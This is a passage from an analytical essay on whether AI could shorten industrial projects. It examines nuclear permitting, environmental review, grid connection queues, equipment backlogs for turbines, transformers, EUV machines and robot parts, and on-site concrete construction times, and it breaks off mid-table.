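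Procedure made a visible difference in two parts of the review. For Dow's reactors, the NRC wrote a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement, and did so alongside the safety review. The final stage was also much faster than for TerraPower. TerraPower's safety evaluation was complete by mid-December 2025, but the NRC did not authorise the permit until 4 March, at least eleven weeks later (NRC, 2026). Dow's final safety report came out on 30 October, and the permit followed ten days later. The looser hearing rules took effect between the two decisions and probably explain much of the difference, though two cases are too few to prove it.

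The best candidate for an effect of AI is a 300-megawatt reactor planned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. The TVA got its permit for the reactor in September 2026, four months ahead of its 17-month schedule. Nearly all of the review took place after SimplifAI's launch. But the review also took place under the president's deadlines and the new hearing rules, and how much each contributed to the four months saved is unknown.

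Dow has not decided whether to build. It may consider a preliminary decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). In June 2025 a spokeswoman said the company did not expect a final decision before 2028, as the American Nuclear Society's *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026) reports. Dow's managers still want to see the finished design and judge whether the company can afford the plant. Dow speaks of a start early in the next decade, while Martucci expects completion "well into next decade".

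So the permit arrived more than a year before Dow could use it. If AI had halved the review, the permit would have come in early 2026, but Dow could not have used it any sooner. The reactors also need an operating licence and a special fuel from a factory that X-energy plans to open in early 2028. The licence review could take another 18 months, although it can run during construction.

A faster licence still has some value here, because X-energy and Dow can now approach suppliers with a permitted design, and X-energy expects later customers to trust the process more. For other projects, the permit does hold up the work. TerraPower planned to start building its reactor within weeks of getting permission, so an early permit may well have brought the start forward. Its plant is still due in 2030, three years after the original target.

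### Does faster review mean weaker review?

San Antonio Bay Waterkeeper, an environmental group near Dow's site, challenged the application in 2025 on safety grounds, and the NRC dismissed its challenges. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Feds Greenlight Construction of Advanced Nuclear Reactors in Texas* (2026) quotes the group's director, Diane Wilson, as saying, "This is outrageous." She objects, among other things, to the spent fuel, which will stay at the site indefinitely because the United States has no permanent storage site for it.

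The more general objection is that a regulator with a fixed deadline will look less closely. *Nuclear Power*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had about 500 fewer staff in June 2026 than in July 2024, mostly because people chose to retire. Over the same period the agency took on new types of reactor. X-energy's reactor is the first with a pebble-bed core that the NRC has approved. It has no conventional containment building, and its emergency zone is 400 metres instead of 16 kilometres. The NRC has also told its independent advisory committee to concentrate on new and noteworthy issues, and has proposed changing a rule that protects people from radiation.

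A fast first permit can also postpone scrutiny. The construction permit doesn't allow Dow to load fuel or run the reactors, and the engineers haven't finished the design. Dow may already have poured the concrete by the time a reviewer finds a serious problem at the operating-licence stage. Rework could then use up some of the time saved at the beginning, as it did at Vogtle.

The NRC denies that it has traded safety for speed. Nieh said the agency had shown it could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines". Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said the choice of a shorter environmental document for Dow's plant reflected the project's "relatively low potential for environmental impacts". The agency also promised that independent judges would still preside over contested hearings (NRC, 2026).

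This reply is partly convincing. Staff can shorten a review without making anyone less safe if they work on several parts at once or stop repeating old analysis. X-energy also bases the smaller emergency zone on a real difference, since its fuel has a coating that holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures. But issuing a permit on time doesn't show that the review was good. The number of serious problems found after the permit is issued would be better evidence, and for these reactors that will take years to gather.

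A regulator could use AI to check every calculation in an application, rather than the sample staff used to check, and still finish sooner. It could also use AI to make up for lost staff and meet the deadline with less human attention. The NRC's emphasis on professional judgment suggests that it wants to avoid the second use, but it may have little choice if the number of applications grows as it expects. GAO found that the NRC had not yet used the powers Congress gave it in 2024 to hire people directly and pay them more.

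### Environmental review

Most industrial projects don't need a licence from the NRC, but many need an environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US agency must study a project's effects before it issues a permit, funding or land. Small projects often qualify for an exemption. Others need an environmental assessment, and those with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. Statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality.

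In 2023 Congress set a limit of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement, along with page limits. An agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can ask a court to enforce it. The time limits do not cover studies that a company does before the official clock starts, which gives agencies a reason to ask for more of the work in advance.

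The government has AI tools for this work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed PermitAI, a set of tools that searches past reviews and helps staff sort public comments. Sorting is a good use of AI because a controversial project can attract tens of thousands of comments, many of them copies of the same letter, and the agency has to respond to the substantive ones. The Council on Environmental Quality also has a tool for finding exemptions that other agencies already use. For a small project, a good match could make the whole assessment unnecessary.

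These tools can't replace fieldwork. If a rare bird nests at a site only in spring, a company that starts its survey in July has to wait nine months. AI could shorten such waits by choosing the site and planning the surveys earlier, or by using old survey data where officials accept it. The NRC expects a similar benefit without AI from a general environmental study that covers many reactors at once, which would save up to 6,000 staff hours per application.

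Lawsuits come after the review. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). On average, a case ended more than four years after the review did. The agencies won about 80% of the cases, so most of the suits delayed projects or made them riskier without changing the legal outcome. Work can continue during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it, but lenders may not want to finance a plant that could lose its permit.

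Agencies have tried to protect themselves from lawsuits by writing longer reviews. AI can help them write long reviews with little effort, and it can check a draft for the gaps that judges have punished before. It can also invent a reference, which would give opponents an easy argument. A Supreme Court ruling of May 2025 may matter more than these effects of AI. The Court told judges to defer to agencies about how much a review must cover, which should make lawsuits harder to win.

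### Grid connection

A power plant also needs a connection to the grid, and so does a factory or data centre unless it makes its own electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. These times include construction and cover only plants that were completed. Of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018, about a fifth were running by the end of 2023.

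The grid operator has to find out how the new plant would affect other users of the grid. Its engineers add the plant to a computer model of the network and look for overloaded lines, both in normal operation and after a line or generator fails. They also check whether circuit breakers could handle the larger short-circuit currents, and whether the system would stay stable after a sudden disturbance. The local grid company then designs the necessary upgrades and prices them.

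Grid connection studies take longer when projects drop out. Suppose ten developers share the cost of a $100 million grid upgrade, at $10 million each. If three withdraw, the other seven owe about $14.3 million each. Some of them may then withdraw too, and engineers have to study the remaining group again. Many developers used to file several speculative requests and keep the cheapest, so withdrawals and repeat studies were common. A 2023 federal rule requires grid operators to study projects in groups, makes developers pay larger deposits and penalises operators for late studies.

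Software has already made the calculations much faster. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, tested the SUGAR program on an old group of connection requests. It reproduced the first phase of the study in ten days, while the original had taken almost two years. SUGAR mostly automates conventional network calculations, so it achieved this speed without a general AI model. PJM, the largest American grid operator, is working with Google on AI tools that bring together and check the data in applications. The Southwest Power Pool, further west, and Hitachi aim to cut study times by 80%.

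Cognitive automation could probably shorten grid connection studies from years to weeks. It could also answer developers' questions before they apply, so that fewer of them file speculative requests to find out the price. But developers would still need time to raise money and accept the costs, and a fast study may show that the plant needs a new power line.

New transmission lines have to go through all the other parts of permitting too, often with many more landowners and local governments than a single factory. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to use federal land in 2008, and construction began in 2023. Faster network studies would have saved little time, because most of those years went on routes, permits and objections.

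AI may save more time by avoiding the need for new power lines. Texas connects power plants faster than most of the country, partly because it lets them connect before every grid upgrade is finished and reduces their output when lines are full. Large electricity users could accept a similar arrangement. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption for 0.25% of the time. A data centre that can postpone some of its computing could accept those terms more easily than a chip factory, where an interruption can ruin the wafers in process.

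### Refusal and waiver

Sometimes the people who live near a project don't want it built, however quickly that could be done. On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

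AI can help a developer to design a plant that uses less water, or to find a town that would welcome it, but it can't overturn a local vote that blocks the plant. The developer then has to start again elsewhere, with new site studies and perhaps a new place in the grid queue. Not all of the measures were outright bans, so some projects may only have to change. The votes show that even a product with rich owners and strong national government support can fail to get local consent.

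Governments can also remove the wait by changing the law. Ohio now has 45-day approvals for some energy projects because of a legal time limit, not AI. In April 2025 the US Department of the Interior announced emergency procedures that reduced environmental assessments to 14 days and full impact statements to about 28. It then reviewed a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. Congress went further in 2024, exempting many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review.

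Governments can speed up permitting in an emergency, as Germany did in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the German government decided to import liquefied natural gas by sea. A special law let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals and limited the time for objections. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened in December, less than ten months after the chancellor announced the plan. Using an existing ship as the terminal avoided years of construction, but under the normal rules the permits alone might have taken more than ten months.

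Such waivers work only where the government wants the project. A court can overturn them, and a new government can restore the old rules while a plant is still under construction. Waivers also don't fix a shortage of power lines or make an undecided owner invest. Removing the permit phase also removes one of the earliest public signs that someone is building a plant.

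## Ordering and manufacturing the equipment

An owner with a permit may still wait years for equipment. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova, one of the three big gas turbine makers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Most of that wait passes before anyone starts work on the buyer's turbine.

### Queue time and fabrication time

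A quoted lead time is queue time plus fabrication time. With *B* orders ahead of the buyer, a yearly output of *r* and a fabrication time of *f* years, the buyer waits

*B*/*r* + *f*

years. Suppose a company ships 100 transformers a year, has 300 orders it hasn't started on, and needs three months to make one transformer. A new buyer waits 300/100 + 0.25 = 3.25 years, or 39 months, and only the last three of those go into making the transformer.

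| What changes | Queue (months) | Fabrication (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Fabrication takes half as long, output stays the same | 36 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| Output doubles at once | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Output doubles after two years | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Fabrication takes half as long, and output doubles as a result | 18 | 1.5 | 19.5 |

Halving the fabrication time saves about six weeks if output stays the same, while doubling output saves 18 months. Output would stay the same if the company received only enough steel for 100 transformers a year, because its workers would finish each one sooner and then wait for more steel.

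The last row shows when faster fabrication does help. Suppose the factory has 25 assembly bays and each transformer occupies one for three months. It can then build 100 transformers a year. If each transformer needed its bay for only six weeks, the factory could build 200 a year, provided it could get enough materials.

Real expansions look more like the fourth row. New capacity usually takes about two years to add, and by then the factory has worked through two-thirds of the queue at the old rate, so a buyer who orders today gets the equipment only six months sooner.

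A buyer in a hurry can also pay another customer for an earlier place in the queue. The buyer may then finish its plant years sooner, but the other customer finishes later, and the factory makes no more transformers than before.

### Gas turbines

On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) said it had shipped 3 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines in the second quarter and signed contracts for another 20 GW. The total under contract rose from 100 to 116 GW. In its results statement, GE Vernova (2026) expected to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

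Those figures are consistent with the 2031 date. If output stays at 20 GW in 2027 and is 27 GW in 2029, halfway between the targets, the company will ship 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 101 GW over the following four years, and the remaining 5 GW of the 116 GW in early 2031.

Some of this queue may never become firm orders, however. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) splits the total into 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations, which customers hold with a deposit. On the same output schedule, the firm orders alone would be filled by the end of 2028. Most reservations will probably become orders, as 10 GW of them did in that quarter, but a buyer who signs now could move up if others drop out. The wait could also lengthen if GE Vernova misses its targets. Shipping 3 GW in a quarter is well short of the 5 GW a quarter needed to ship 20 GW in a year.

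Fabrication time is harder to estimate for turbines than for transformers. The US Energy Information Administration assumes a lead time of two years for a whole power plant with a combustion turbine and no steam turbine, so making the turbine should take less than that. If so, at least half of a five-year wait for a turbine is spent in the queue.

Changing supplier wouldn't shorten the wait much. Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines, both growing.

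### Transformers

Large transformers connect power plants and big electricity users to high-voltage lines. POWER cites an October 2025 analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that put the average lead time for power transformers at 128 weeks. Making one takes about three months, or 13 weeks, so manufacturing accounts for roughly 10% of the lead time.

Some of that wait isn't strictly a queue, because manufacturers design large transformers for each customer and have to order special steel and copper wire before they can start. Wood Mackenzie's figure is twice the level before 2022, so buyers waited more than a year even then, about five times as long as fabrication takes. The present shortage therefore accounts for only about half of the wait. AI could reduce some of the other half through faster design and more standard models.

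The time saved on a project would still depend on its other equipment. Wood Mackenzie put the lead time for switchgear, which switches and protects electrical circuits, at 44 weeks. A substation needs both a transformer and switchgear, so getting the transformer in less than 44 weeks doesn't help unless the switchgear also comes sooner.

Transformer makers are expanding slowly. GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to buy one of them, Prolec. Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a summary of an earnings call, reports that Prolec has invested about $300 million in plants in the United States and Mexico. Its capital spending was due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, so even a company expanding existing plants expects about two years between the spending and the sales.

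### EUV lithography machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers need to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its annual reports. Buyers usually wait 12 to 18 months for one.

The optics come first. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. The German company Zeiss polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometre and coats them with dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Zeiss repeatedly measures and corrects the surface, and a better plan can't remove many of those rounds. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, in which a laser from the German company Trumpf hits tens of thousands of tin droplets a second.

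ASML then assembles the modules in clean halls and tests the machine, which takes four to five months. It takes the machine apart for shipping, because it weighs about 180 tonnes and fills several cargo planes. At the customer's fab, engineers put it back together and adjust it. Assembly and installation together take seven to nine months, and the fab still has to qualify the machine for production.

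The transformer formula applies to these halls too. ASML builds 48 machines a year and each takes four and a half months to assemble, so about 18 are in assembly at any time. If AI cut assembly time by a third, the same halls could handle 72 a year. But ASML would then need 72 sets of mirrors a year from Zeiss, and without them the halls would stand empty for part of the year.

Part of the apparent queue at ASML is therefore fabrication time at its suppliers. This makes delivery of EUV machines harder to speed up than delivery of transformers. Money can buy more bays and workers, but few people know how to make these mirrors, and the machines that polish and measure them are also specialised.

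### Parts for robots

Full automation needs many robots, which have their own parts suppliers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière then ask how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if all of it went into humanoids.

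Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, set the tightest limit on humanoid robot production. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots a year. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four. That limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers aren't holding production back yet.

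Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand were to surge suddenly, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers require micrometre rather than nanometre precision and can be made without a cleanroom. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily, and their suppliers and customers are close by.

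A tenfold increase in reducers would soon make other parts scarce. The last column below divides 5 million by each of the report's ceilings.

| Part | Humanoids a year at present output | Increase needed for 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 10-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 5-fold |
| Torque sensors, precise position encoders | 1,250,000 | 4-fold |
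| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 3.3-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 1.1-fold |

Car makers and other industries won't give up all their parts, which lowers these ceilings. But public data on several of the parts are poor and real output is probably larger, which could raise them. The ceilings also depend on the robot's design. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière warn that such hands could triple the demand for reducers or more. A tripling would cut the present ceiling to about 170,000 robots.

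Better AI could, however, reduce the number of reducers each robot needs, which would require no new factory. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, using software to make up for cheap hardware. A robot that needs fewer joints also needs fewer reducers.

Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the expansion and robots don't yet help build robots, so the numbers could be higher with AI in charge. Much of 2028 would still go into building capacity.

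### What AI can do about the wait

The easiest way to save time is to order equipment earlier, and AI can help buyers decide sooner which machine they want. Power Magazine's *The EPC Partnership Paradigm* describes KADE, software from the contractor Kiewit that builds a 3D model of an industrial plant from process diagrams, equipment lists and a site layout. A developer who has such a model in the first week can reserve a turbine months before the detailed drawings exist.

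Large buyers already order early without AI. The utility Entergy has secured 90% of the materials for its transmission projects through 2030 and some turbine equipment for 2031 and 2032, according to POWER. If everyone orders a year earlier, the factory still ships the same number of turbines. Early ordering could lengthen the queue, because some customers will reserve machines for plants they never build. Kiewit says KADE's speed lets its estimators submit more bids, and many of them will lose. Speculative connection requests lengthened grid operators' queues in the same way.

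AI can also search for substitutes. It could go through thousands of suppliers' catalogues, find a transformer that another project no longer needs, and redesign the substation around it. In December 2025 GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it was trying to get an extra 2 GW from its plant at Belfort in France by making an older type of 90-megawatt turbine. The older turbines burn more fuel for the same electricity, but the company has made more than a thousand of them and needed no new capital spending. Other firms sell small turbines derived from aircraft engines, including one mentioned by Power Magazine that advertises whole power plants in 90 to 180 days. That is a sales claim, and such a firm can deliver that quickly only while it has turbines in stock. Still, a data centre owner facing a five-year queue might well accept the extra fuel cost.

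The largest gain would come from more output at existing plants, since that shortens the wait for every buyer. GE Vernova was also looking for another 2 GW at its other gas turbine plant, in Greenville, South Carolina. The 4 GW from both plants compares with a planned output of 20 GW a year, and neither plan involves a new factory. AI could help find such gains at any plant by predicting when machines will fail, reducing the number of rejected parts or improving the schedule of the slowest work station. There is little evidence so far of how much output this would add. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova is investing in AI to automate its business processes, but the benefit it mentions is a higher profit margin.

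Under cognitive automation, a factory still has to hire and train people to run at night. A plant that works two eight-hour shifts five days a week runs for 80 of the week's 168 hours. Under full automation, robots could work the remaining hours and roughly double output in the same building, as in the third row of the transformer table. Few factories could reach that figure, because their most expensive machines often run around the clock already and all machines need maintenance. Doubling output would also require twice as much steel from suppliers.

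### Suppliers need suppliers too

When existing plants are full, making more equipment requires new plants, and building those involves the same delays. For example, more gas turbines require more turbine blades, which specialised foundries cast from nickel alloys. A new foundry needs a design, permits, a building, furnaces and commissioning. The furnace manufacturer has its own queue of orders, and the foundry also has to order a transformer for its grid connection.

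The length of this delay depends partly on when each firm starts. In a hypothetical example, a transformer factory takes 12 months to build and a steel mill to supply it takes 24. Full output takes 36 months if the steel company waits until the new factory is short of steel, but 24 if both start together. Firms often wait because they may lose money if they build based on someone else's forecast. An AI that planned for the whole supply chain, or that could guarantee the orders, would save a year in this example without speeding up any of the work.

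The chain also ends at the point where the extra demand is small compared with what an industry already makes. Denain and Rivière count 7 billion cameras made a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are similarly plentiful. Someone who wants a single robot factory may have to go down only one or two levels to reach parts that anyone can buy.

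An economy that is trying to double everything at once needs new capacity at every level of the supply chain, so a shortage of transformers would delay the building of new transformer factories.

### Queues and cautious investment

The main counterargument is that the queues exist because manufacturers chose not to build more capacity years ago. They held back because a factory that opens just as demand falls can ruin its owner, and gas turbine makers remember the collapse that followed the American boom around 2000. On this view, a five-year queue reflects how much risk managers will take and is a poor guide to how fast industry could grow if customers were certain to keep buying.

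GE Vernova's plans are fairly good evidence for this. Utility Dive reported that in October 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, did not yet see a reason to go beyond 20 GW a year. Nine months later the company planned to reach 30 GW in 2030. Demand and prices had risen enormously, and no technical breakthrough explains the change. ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. ASML may be another example, since in 2022 it planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, nearly twice what it sold in 2025.

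The same plans also show how slowly even a willing manufacturer expands. GE Vernova expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, up from 47 GW at the start of 2025, yet it plans to take until 2030 to raise output by half. It may still be holding back, because more than half of its contracts in July were only reservations. But it would surely like to sell more turbines at these prices in 2027 if it could make them.

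Wartime production is the closest thing to a test of how fast manufacturing can grow when demand is certain. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War's surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. In their more comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. With government money and wartime urgency, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. Capable robots might attract far more capital than any of these products did, but wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks, which no private buyer can do.

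Strong demand would probably shorten the queues for equipment a great deal, but only over two to four years. AI managers might do it faster, particularly if robots can staff extra shifts in existing factories. An owner who wants a plant within a year can't count on shorter queues, and would have to use equipment that someone has already made or reserved.

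## Building on site

According to Exyte, building a fab takes eleven months longer in the United States than in Taiwan. Chemistry can't explain most of that gap, because concrete hardens in much the same way in both places.

### From bare ground to connected machines

Ground works come first. Crews clear and drain the site, dig, and raise low areas by spreading soil in thin layers. A roller compacts each layer and a technician tests it before the next one goes down. In dry weather, the number of machines determines how fast this work goes. Wet clay won't compact properly, so extra machines don't help after heavy rain. On weak ground, crews also have to install piles, long columns that carry the load down to firmer soil, and then the number of piling rigs matters most.

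For the foundations, carpenters build formwork, the moulds that hold wet concrete in shape, and other workers tie steel reinforcing bars inside it. An inspector has to check the bars before the pour, because the concrete will hide them. A bigger crew speeds up everything until the concrete is in, but how fast the concrete then hardens depends on its chemistry.

A steel frame goes up about as fast as trucks deliver the pieces and cranes lift them, and the cranes stop in high wind. A concrete frame rises floor by floor, and each floor has to harden enough to carry the work above it.

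The slowest stage in a complicated plant is usually mechanical and electrical installation. Blaschitz's figures for a large fab imply about 100,000 connections in the cleanroom alone. Pipefitters, electricians and duct installers all need the same few metres of ceiling, so space soon limits the pace, and doubling the crews in a full room mostly makes people wait for each other. Inspectors also have to test pipes and welds before crews insulate them. Late deliveries cause further delays. The McKinsey article *Semiconductor fabs* reports that key mechanical and electrical systems have arrived late on too many recent projects, even when suppliers had confirmed early orders.

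When a site lacks space for more workers during the day, work can continue at night. A crew that works 50 hours a week leaves the site empty for the other 118. If a steel frame takes that crew 20 weeks, or 1,000 hours, crews working around the clock at the same rate would finish it in six weeks, provided the steel arrived in time. Without robots, an owner can do this only by finding more workers, and McKinsey says that American fab builders already compete with housebuilders and other industries for them.

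### How fast concrete gains strength

Cement hardens by reacting with water, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Engineers crush samples to measure the strength in megapascals (MPa). For concrete made with ordinary Portland cement and kept moist at about 20 °C, a standard formula puts the strength after *t* days at

*t* / (4 + 0.85*t*)

of its value at 28 days. For concrete that reaches 40 MPa at 28 days, this gives:

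| Age (days) | Share of 28-day strength | Strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 8 |
| 3 | 46% | 18 |
| 7 | 70% | 28 |
| 14 | 88% | 35 |
| 28 | 100% | 40 |

The 28 days associated with concrete are mainly a test age, though people often mistake them for a waiting time. The American Concrete Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, unless the contract specifies otherwise, the 28-day test decides whether the concrete meets the specified strength. Tests at three and seven days only track its early progress. Builders don't stop work for the result. A building can rise two or three storeys before the 28-day test, according to an article for Engineers Ireland by two employees of the cement supplier Ecocem. Builders take that risk because they know well how concrete gains strength over time.

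Builders wait until the concrete is strong enough for the next step. According to the same article, formwork can come off a wall at 2 to 5 MPa and off a slab at about 15 to 25 MPa. By the formula, 40 MPa concrete reaches 15 MPa after a little over two days and 25 MPa after a little over five. Many contracts specify a time instead of a strength, typically 16 to 24 hours for walls and three to seven days for slabs.

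Some of that waiting is unnecessary, because concrete in a thick slab heats itself and hardens faster than a small sample in a laboratory tank. At an Irish waste incinerator, a foundation slab had to reach a strength of 35 MPa before the builders could pour a wall on it. After four days, the standard samples had reached only 28 MPa. Samples the crew had kept at the slab's temperature had reached 47 MPa, so the builders went ahead with the wall one or two days earlier than the standard samples would have allowed.

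The plan can cause much of the delay, as it did with a crane foundation in Dublin. The concrete needed a strength of 37 MPa and had more than 40 after three days, but the crew put up the crane on day seven, as scheduled. An AI that read the temperature sensors and rescheduled the next job for an earlier day could recover some of the four days in between, if the crane and its crew were free. Ecocem sells the slag cement in these mixes and has an interest in showing that it hardens fast enough, though the measurements are straightforward.

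### Faster mixes and precast parts

AI can also help find concrete mixes that harden sooner. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 500 strength measurements from 123 mixes. Its typical error was 690 pounds per square inch, or nearly 5 MPa. That is accurate enough to choose which mixes to test next. But a wall needs only 5 MPa before its formwork comes off, so a crew still has to measure the concrete's strength.

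Meta, which helped develop the model, used one of the model's mixes in part of a data centre slab in Rosemount, Minnesota. Meta (2026) says the mix reached full structural strength 43% faster than the original formula. ENR gives the target as 4,000 pounds per square inch, about 28 MPa. If the old mix took seven days to reach that strength, the new one would take four or five, depending on how Meta calculated the percentage. That would save two or three days on a pour, but only if the next job could not start until the slab reached that strength. Meta also says that the requirements for laboratory validation, field trials and engineers' approval have not changed.

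The mix also had to cut carbon emissions, which made the task more difficult because low-carbon concrete tends to harden more slowly (Meta, 2025). Some of the AI's work therefore goes into offsetting that delay.

Concrete that hardens much faster has existed for decades. CP Tech Center's *Calcium Sulfoaluminate Cements* (2024) reports that concrete made with these cements typically reaches a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch after three hours. California's road agency uses rapid-strength concrete to replace motorway slabs overnight. According to IronPros' *California Measures Long-Term Performance of Rapid Strength Concrete for Pavement Restoration*, crews close the lane at about 11 pm, remove the broken slab, pour a new one and reopen the lane at 5 am.

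These cements remain mostly a repair material. A Texas study, *Investigating the Use of Rapid Setting Hydraulic Cements (RSHCs) for Structural Applications*, aimed to show that they would also work in structures. Rapid-setting cements cost more than Portland cement and leave a crew less time to place and smooth the concrete before it sets. Road agencies accept these drawbacks because closing a motorway is expensive. A factory owner who valued each day of output as highly might make the same choice.

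Precast concrete removes most of the wait for concrete to harden on site. A factory casts beams, columns or wall panels in reusable moulds and cures them with heat, often from steam, in a cycle of up to about 18 hours. The parts arrive hard, so the site crew only has to lift them into place and join them.

The time needed to build a concrete frame depends on both the labour and how long the concrete takes to harden. In a hypothetical five-storey building, each floor takes six ten-hour days of work followed by four days of hardening, so the frame takes 50 days. Robots working around the clock at the same pace would do the 60 hours of work in two and a half days, which would cut the total to 32.5 days. Using a concrete that was ready in six hours, without the robots, would cut it to about 30 days. Both changes together would cut it to about 14.

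### Thick foundations

Fast-hardening concrete is a poor choice for very thick pours, because the hardening reaction gives off heat. In a thin slab the heat escapes almost as fast as it forms, but in a block more than about a metre thick it builds up. *Mass Concrete for Buildings and Bridges* (Gajda, 2007) describes two ways this heat can cause damage. Some concretes that get hotter than about 70 °C later form a mineral that expands inside them and causes cracks. Cracks can also form if the core is much hotter than the surface, so many contracts limit the difference to about 20 °C.

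For a pour more than two metres thick, Gajda estimates the temperature rise in degrees Celsius as 0.13 times the kilograms of cement per cubic metre. With 350 kg of cement, concrete poured at 20 °C warms by about 46 °C and peaks at about 66 °C, usually within one to three days. A two-metre pour then cools by only about 1 to 1.5 °C a day. If the air is at 15 °C, the crew can't safely remove the insulation that keeps the surface warm until the core cools to 35 °C, which takes roughly another three to four and a half weeks. Gajda and VanGeem (2002) likewise write that insulation often has to stay on for several weeks or longer. A mix with 500 kg of cement would gain strength sooner but peak at 85 °C, well over the limit.

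Even here, the minimum time depends partly on money. Running cold water through pipes inside the concrete can cut the cooling time by half or more, but *Phase II investigation and guidelines for best practices of mass concrete construction* found this kind of active cooling to be three times as expensive as passive methods. Builders can also use less cement or chill the ingredients. The 20 °C rule comes from experience with unreinforced concrete in Europe more than 50 years before Gajda and VanGeem wrote, and they recommend calculating a limit for each structure instead. That limit rises as the concrete gets stronger, so builders can remove the insulation much sooner. An AI engineer could calculate the limit for every pour at little cost.

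Crews can sometimes keep building while concrete cools. The incinerator's foundation slab was 1.1 metres thick, and its wall went up after four days. The wait matters more when a foundation is so thick that crews must pour it in layers. Gajda warns that cool concrete poured onto a hot layer can crack that layer and bond badly to it, so crews may need to wait a significant time between pours.

### Record builds and conversions

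The fastest projects suggest how much of a normal schedule is necessary. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at best six to nine months in China, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. The best Chinese times assume huge demand and unlimited money, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but 15 months or more of a typical Western schedule can't be due to the physics of concrete and steel.

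The main example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay on how fast an automated economy could grow, gives 168 days for the same factory. The 168 days cover building the plant, while the eight months also include getting the line to make its first cars. Some accounts count 168 working days, which would be nearly eight months at five days a week, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Either way, Tesla already made the car elsewhere, had bought the land months earlier, and had strong support from the city government.

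Converting an existing plant in the West can be about as fast as building a new one in China. Denain and Rivière put a full refit of an American car plant at six to ten months, and give eight to ten for Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which is switching from petrol to electric vehicles. Ford stopped making petrol cars there in December 2025 and promised the electric model for 2027, so the Louisville figure in their April 2026 report must have been a planned duration.

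Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, or about four months. Black & Veatch estimates 18 months for a data centre. xAI moved into an empty appliance factory, and it brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

| Project | Reported time | What the time covers | What the owner already had |
|---|---|---|---|
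| Tesla, Shanghai | 168 days | building the plant | land, a proven car, official support |
| Tesla, Shanghai | 8 months | groundbreaking to trial cars | the same |
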